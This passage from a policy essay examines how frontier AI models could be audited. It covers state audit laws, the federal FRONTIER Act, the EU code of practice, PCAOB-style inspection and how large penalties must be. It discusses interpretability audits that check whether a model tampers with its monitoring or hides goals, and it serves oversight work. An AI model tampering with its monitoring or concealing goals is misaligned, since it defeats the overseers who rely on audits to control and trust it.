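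Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study auditor licensing and recommend a law, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five IVOs and that a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

### The federal bill

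The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than any of these laws. Six members, drawn from both parties, are sponsoring the bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits.

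Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. This would close a gap in the Illinois law, because a company couldn't satisfy the IVO simply by keeping modest promises.

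Some of the bill's less prominent provisions would especially help interpretability auditors. The IVO would have to describe any material limits on its access. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording first. Both the IVO and the developer would keep the supporting materials for at least five years. A new under secretary of commerce could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, although the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it.

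Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence. It could lose the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer was to blame for not acting. This rule would give IVOs a reason to be thorough, but also a reason to recommend remedies for problems that may not exist. Testing IVOs on models with nothing wrong would show whether they were doing that.

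Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An interpretability audit could support one step in the argument that a model meets this standard, such as the claim that the model doesn't tamper with its monitoring. Someone would still have to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, which can't be done by analyzing activations.

The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This may attract firms that would otherwise fear ruinous lawsuits, but a merely careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence. The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own audit duties, so they couldn't make up for weak federal inspections. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026)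 names Illinois SB 315 among the measures the bill targets.

### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code says that evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including its activations and gradients where appropriate. It suggests at least 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations.

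A team with that access could run probes and steer the model, so the code comes closest to providing for an interpretability audit. But "where appropriate" is open to dispute, and evaluators don't have to show how often their tools miss a problem.

In Washington, six companies have made voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that their accord covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed in December to the accord's first deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and form an internal team to monitor model safety. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for safety controls, and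 they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

Companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors might use are due. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31.

The table compares what these rules say about auditors' access.

| Rule | Access for auditors | Interpretability or white-box access |
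|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Not mentioned |
| California SB 813 | None specified, since no developer has to hire an IVO | Not mentioned |
| California AB 1405 | The official digest describes duties for auditors, not rights of access | Not mentioned in the digest |
| Virginia HB 797 | None yet; it orders a study | A matter for the later law |
| FRONTIER Act | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other necessary information | Not mentioned in the audit provisions |
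| EU code of practice | Adequate access to the model, with time and computing power | Activations and gradients, where appropriate |
| White House accord | None in the published deadlines | Not mentioned in the published deadlines |

The wording of these texts could decide whether an interpretability audit is possible. An Illinois auditor could argue that a model's weights are "materials", but the law's examples are documents, and the developer could reply that checking compliance with a written framework doesn't require a probe. The federal bill's use of the word "systems" gives auditors a better basis for running experiments on a model. Both texts let developers restrict what auditors copy or keep, so auditors might be unable to save the activations that a second team would need to check their work.

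Legislators could add one sentence to the law that gives auditors the right to run their own analysis, on the developer's machines, of the activations of the released model and earlier checkpoints. The right would apply when a claim concerns what a model represents or intends, and the law wouldn't have to name any tool.

### How accounting inspects its auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to inspect financial auditors. An accounting firm must register with the board before it may audit a company listed on an American stock exchange. The board inspects firms annually if they have more than 100 such clients, and most others at least once every three years.

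Inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits, mostly ones they consider risky and some at random. The firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors concentrate on the hardest parts of each audit instead of repeating all of it. They read the working papers, question the audit team and decide whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. Part of the inspection report is public, but criticisms of the firm's general quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

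Inspectors of financial audits have often found poor work. In the 2024 inspections, auditors had signed their opinion without enough evidence in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four biggest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The clients' accounts weren't necessarily wrong in these cases, and the rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose riskier ones. Still, these firms have detailed standards and decades of experience, and they know that inspectors are coming. Auditors of AI models have none of these advantages, so they are unlikely to do better at first.

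The board can fine firms, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread cheating in internal training exams, its largest fine until then. But the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in 2019 that the board had identified 808 seriously defective audits by the Big Four's American firms in 16 years and fined them a total of $6.5 million. That comes to about $8,000 per defective audit. Many of those defects may have been honest mistakes for which a fine would be the wrong response, but $8,000 would hardly persuade a large firm to spend more on its audits.

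An inspector also has to keep its plans secret. Former PCAOB employees working at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, and the firm's staff reviewed and altered some of the files before the inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on exams. AI inspectors and auditors would recruit from the same small group of people, so inspection plans would be at risk of leaking in the same way.

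Critics question whether the board is worth its cost. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and transfer its work to the securities regulator, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate. Research gives the board some support. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. This doesn't directly show how many errors the inspections prevented.

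In a 2025 review, Britain's Financial Reporting Council examined how the country's six largest audit firms manage their automated tools, some of which use AI. The firms tested tools before letting staff use them, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked usage, for example to manage licences.

An interpretability auditor could easily do the same. Its managers might know that analysts used a natural language autoencoder in 40 audits, but not whether it helped them find anything. An inspector should therefore ask for each tool's record on models with known problems, and for cases where an analyst rejected the tool's output or relied on it and was wrong.

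### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an audit firm can save $50,000 by skipping the random-weight controls. Inspectors re-examine 10% of audits and would notice the missing work 70% of the time. The chance of getting caught is therefore 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. Skipping pays unless the penalty F satisfies

0.07 × F > $50,000

The fine, F, has to be more than about $714,000. Illinois's $1 million maximum would be enough if it applied to auditors, but only when the skipped work would have cost less than $70,000. An auditor could easily save more than that by leaving out a few months of a specialist's work.

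The penalty must be even larger if inspectors sometimes accuse auditors who did the work. If inspectors wrongly find missing work in 5% of the sound audits they re-examine, doing the work reduces the chance of a penalty by only 6.5 percentage points, and F must exceed about $769,000. Inspectors should therefore reserve heavy fines for failures that records can prove, such as runs missing from a log. When inspectors disagree with how an auditor labelled a feature, they could order a second analysis instead.

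Many evaluators are small nonprofits that couldn't pay $714,000. If a firm can lose at most $200,000, the chance of detection has to be above 25%, which means re-examining about 36% of audits. That would be expensive in accounting, where there are thousands of audits a year. If the leading AI developers need only 12 audits a year between them, four or five would have to be re-examined. Losing its licence would add to a firm's penalty, although a regulator might hesitate to revoke the licence of one of the few competent firms.

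This calculation assumes that the firm weighs the costs deliberately. Well-meaning auditors skip work for other reasons, such as a looming release date or a belief that the controls are unnecessary. A penalty may still help, because it gives a junior analyst an argument for taking another week. But it doesn't prevent mistakes that auditors don't know they are making. Inspectors have to find those mistakes and tell the firm, preferably with enough detail that other firms can learn from them.

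### Inspecting an interpretability audit

An inspector of interpretability audits could work much like the PCAOB. After auditors submitted their reports, the inspector would choose some audits at random and others because of warning signs, such as a very short search or a tool new to the firm. It would then trace one conclusion from each back through the records.

An audit might claim that a model tampers with its monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 coding runs. The inspector could compare the hash in the audit log with the hash of the released model, count the runs, and check whether the detector caught the known cases of tampering mixed in with the runs. These checks need little knowledge of interpretability. A specialist would then rerun the code, look at the analyses the auditors tried and dropped, and read a sample of transcripts without seeing the original verdicts.

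Firms would take proficiency tests separately, since a firm with perfect records may still miss most hidden goals.

For some years, the inspector would be able to say little about which firms were best. If it re-examined four of a firm's audits and found one deficient, the 95% confidence interval for the firm's true deficiency rate would run from about 1% to 81%. The inspector would do better to publish what went wrong in each deficient audit than to rank firms by their deficiency rates.

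### Who should do the auditing and inspecting

Brundage and colleagues propose creating a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors could also earn endorsements for particular specialities. An endorsement in interpretability would be more informative to a developer than a general licence, provided that auditors had to find planted problems to earn it.

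They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the developer. They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

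The assurance levels measure how much an auditor has to trust the company, not how well the auditor's tools work. An auditor could be certain that it had the right model, complete records and an honest developer, and still use a probe that misses most hidden goals. If its tools were only as sensitive as AuditBench's agents were on the hardest models, even a clean result at level 4 would be weak evidence. An audit report should therefore give both the assurance level and the measured sensitivity.

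Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computer systems, hardware and management as well as its models. They warn against drawing conclusions about the whole from an isolated part, and an interpretability audit covers only one part. Auditors could use it to learn whether a model seems to understand that it is breaking a rule, but not whether anyone at the company would act on the finding.

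Kalkar and colleagues argue that findings by IVOs, the licensed organisations in the federal bill, should apply only to a particular version of a system, with stated uses and limits, and should never become a general endorsement of the developer. This narrow scope suits interpretability. The bill would also let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, so a general audit firm could hire an interpretability team.

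The fit is also worse because Kalkar and colleagues see an IVO's job as verifying that a system meets specified requirements, and nobody has yet specified good requirements for a model's internals. They also want lawmakers, not IVOs, to decide which risks need regulation. That sensibly limits the power of private firms, but an IVO that only checked requirements might ignore an alarming feature that no requirement covered. Its licence should oblige it to report such discoveries.

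Most large companies also have an internal audit department, which checks whether other departments follow the company's rules. In a well-run bank, the department's head reports to a committee of the board, so managers can't easily suppress a finding. An AI developer could have such a department check its interpretability team's work. The department would have access to every checkpoint from the first day of training and wouldn't need a contract or a security review for each audit.

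Internal auditors work for the company, so outsiders have little reason to trust their verdict on whether a model has a hidden goal. They may be most useful for checking that the planned interpretability work was done. They can do this by comparing the plan with the logs before each release, which doesn't require knowing how to interpret a model's features.

A government institute could do the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing, because there are only about five leading developers. An institute wouldn't depend on the developer for its next contract and could keep secret test models for years. If it had the legal power, it could also compare several companies' models with the same tools, which a private auditor's confidentiality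 agreements might prevent.

The institute would need enough staff to keep up. One proposal, on which the Institute for Security and Technology commented, would require a US government centre to test models before release, but would let developers go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. If the centre were short-staffed, models could be released before it had finished its tests, and a reader might not learn which parts it had skipped. Government could start by inspecting other people's audits, a smaller job that needs fewer specialists and doesn't hold up every release.

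These institutions could share the work. For the claim about tampering, the internal audit department could confirm that all 5,000 runs used the right model, an IVO could do the analysis, and a public inspector could re-examine about a third of the IVO's audits. This would cost more than a single audit, but each body would do something the others do badly. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated combining IVOs with other mechanisms at least as highly as using IVOs alone for catching real harms.

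### Objections to compulsory audits

Compulsory audits may turn into checklists, which Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, name as one of their main worries. If a rule required auditors to train a deception probe and report its accuracy, a firm could train one on easy examples, report 99% and test no further. Some parts of an audit do belong on a checklist, such as matching hashes and counting runs, because even careful people forget them. For the rest, regulators can rely on proficiency tests with new planted problems each time.

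The industry might also capture the system. Kalkar and colleagues warn that poorly designed mandates leave oversight open to capture, and that letting evaluators work inside developers on the developers' terms is already a step toward it. A public inspector could be captured too, particularly if its staff hoped to work for the firms they inspected. Random selection, published findings and a waiting period before staff move between the inspector and the industry would help. So would the federal bill's requirement that Congress's audit office report every year on how independent IVOs are from the industry. Some ties will remain because there are so few experts, which is a reason to have more than one body examine the same evidence.

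Technical standards also become outdated quickly in this field. The federal bill deals with this better than most, because regulators would review the requirements for frameworks every year and could withdraw a licence from an IVO with obsolete methods. California's agency must revise its criteria as technology changes. But frequent revisions make it harder to compare one year's audits with the next year's, and give companies more opportunities to lobby. Legislators can reduce the need for revisions by requiring checks and records rather than particular tools.

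False reassurance is harder to prevent. A legal requirement makes an audit look official, and the public may take "passed its annual audit" to mean that a model is safe. In Illinois, passing would mean only that the company had substantially followed the law and its own framework. California's SB 813 would let a company sued over harm from its AI cite an audit in its defence, though a court would not have to treat the audit as conclusive. A developer could then benefit from an audit that had little chance of finding the problem.

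Companies that make misleading claims about their audits already run some legal risk. Illinois forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that advertised a compliance audit as proof that its model had no hidden goals might be breaking that rule. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest misreading of an audit may well go unpunished. Legislators could make these misreadings less likely by requiring auditors to state on the first page of every report which claim they tested, on which model, and how often their method finds a problem when one exists.
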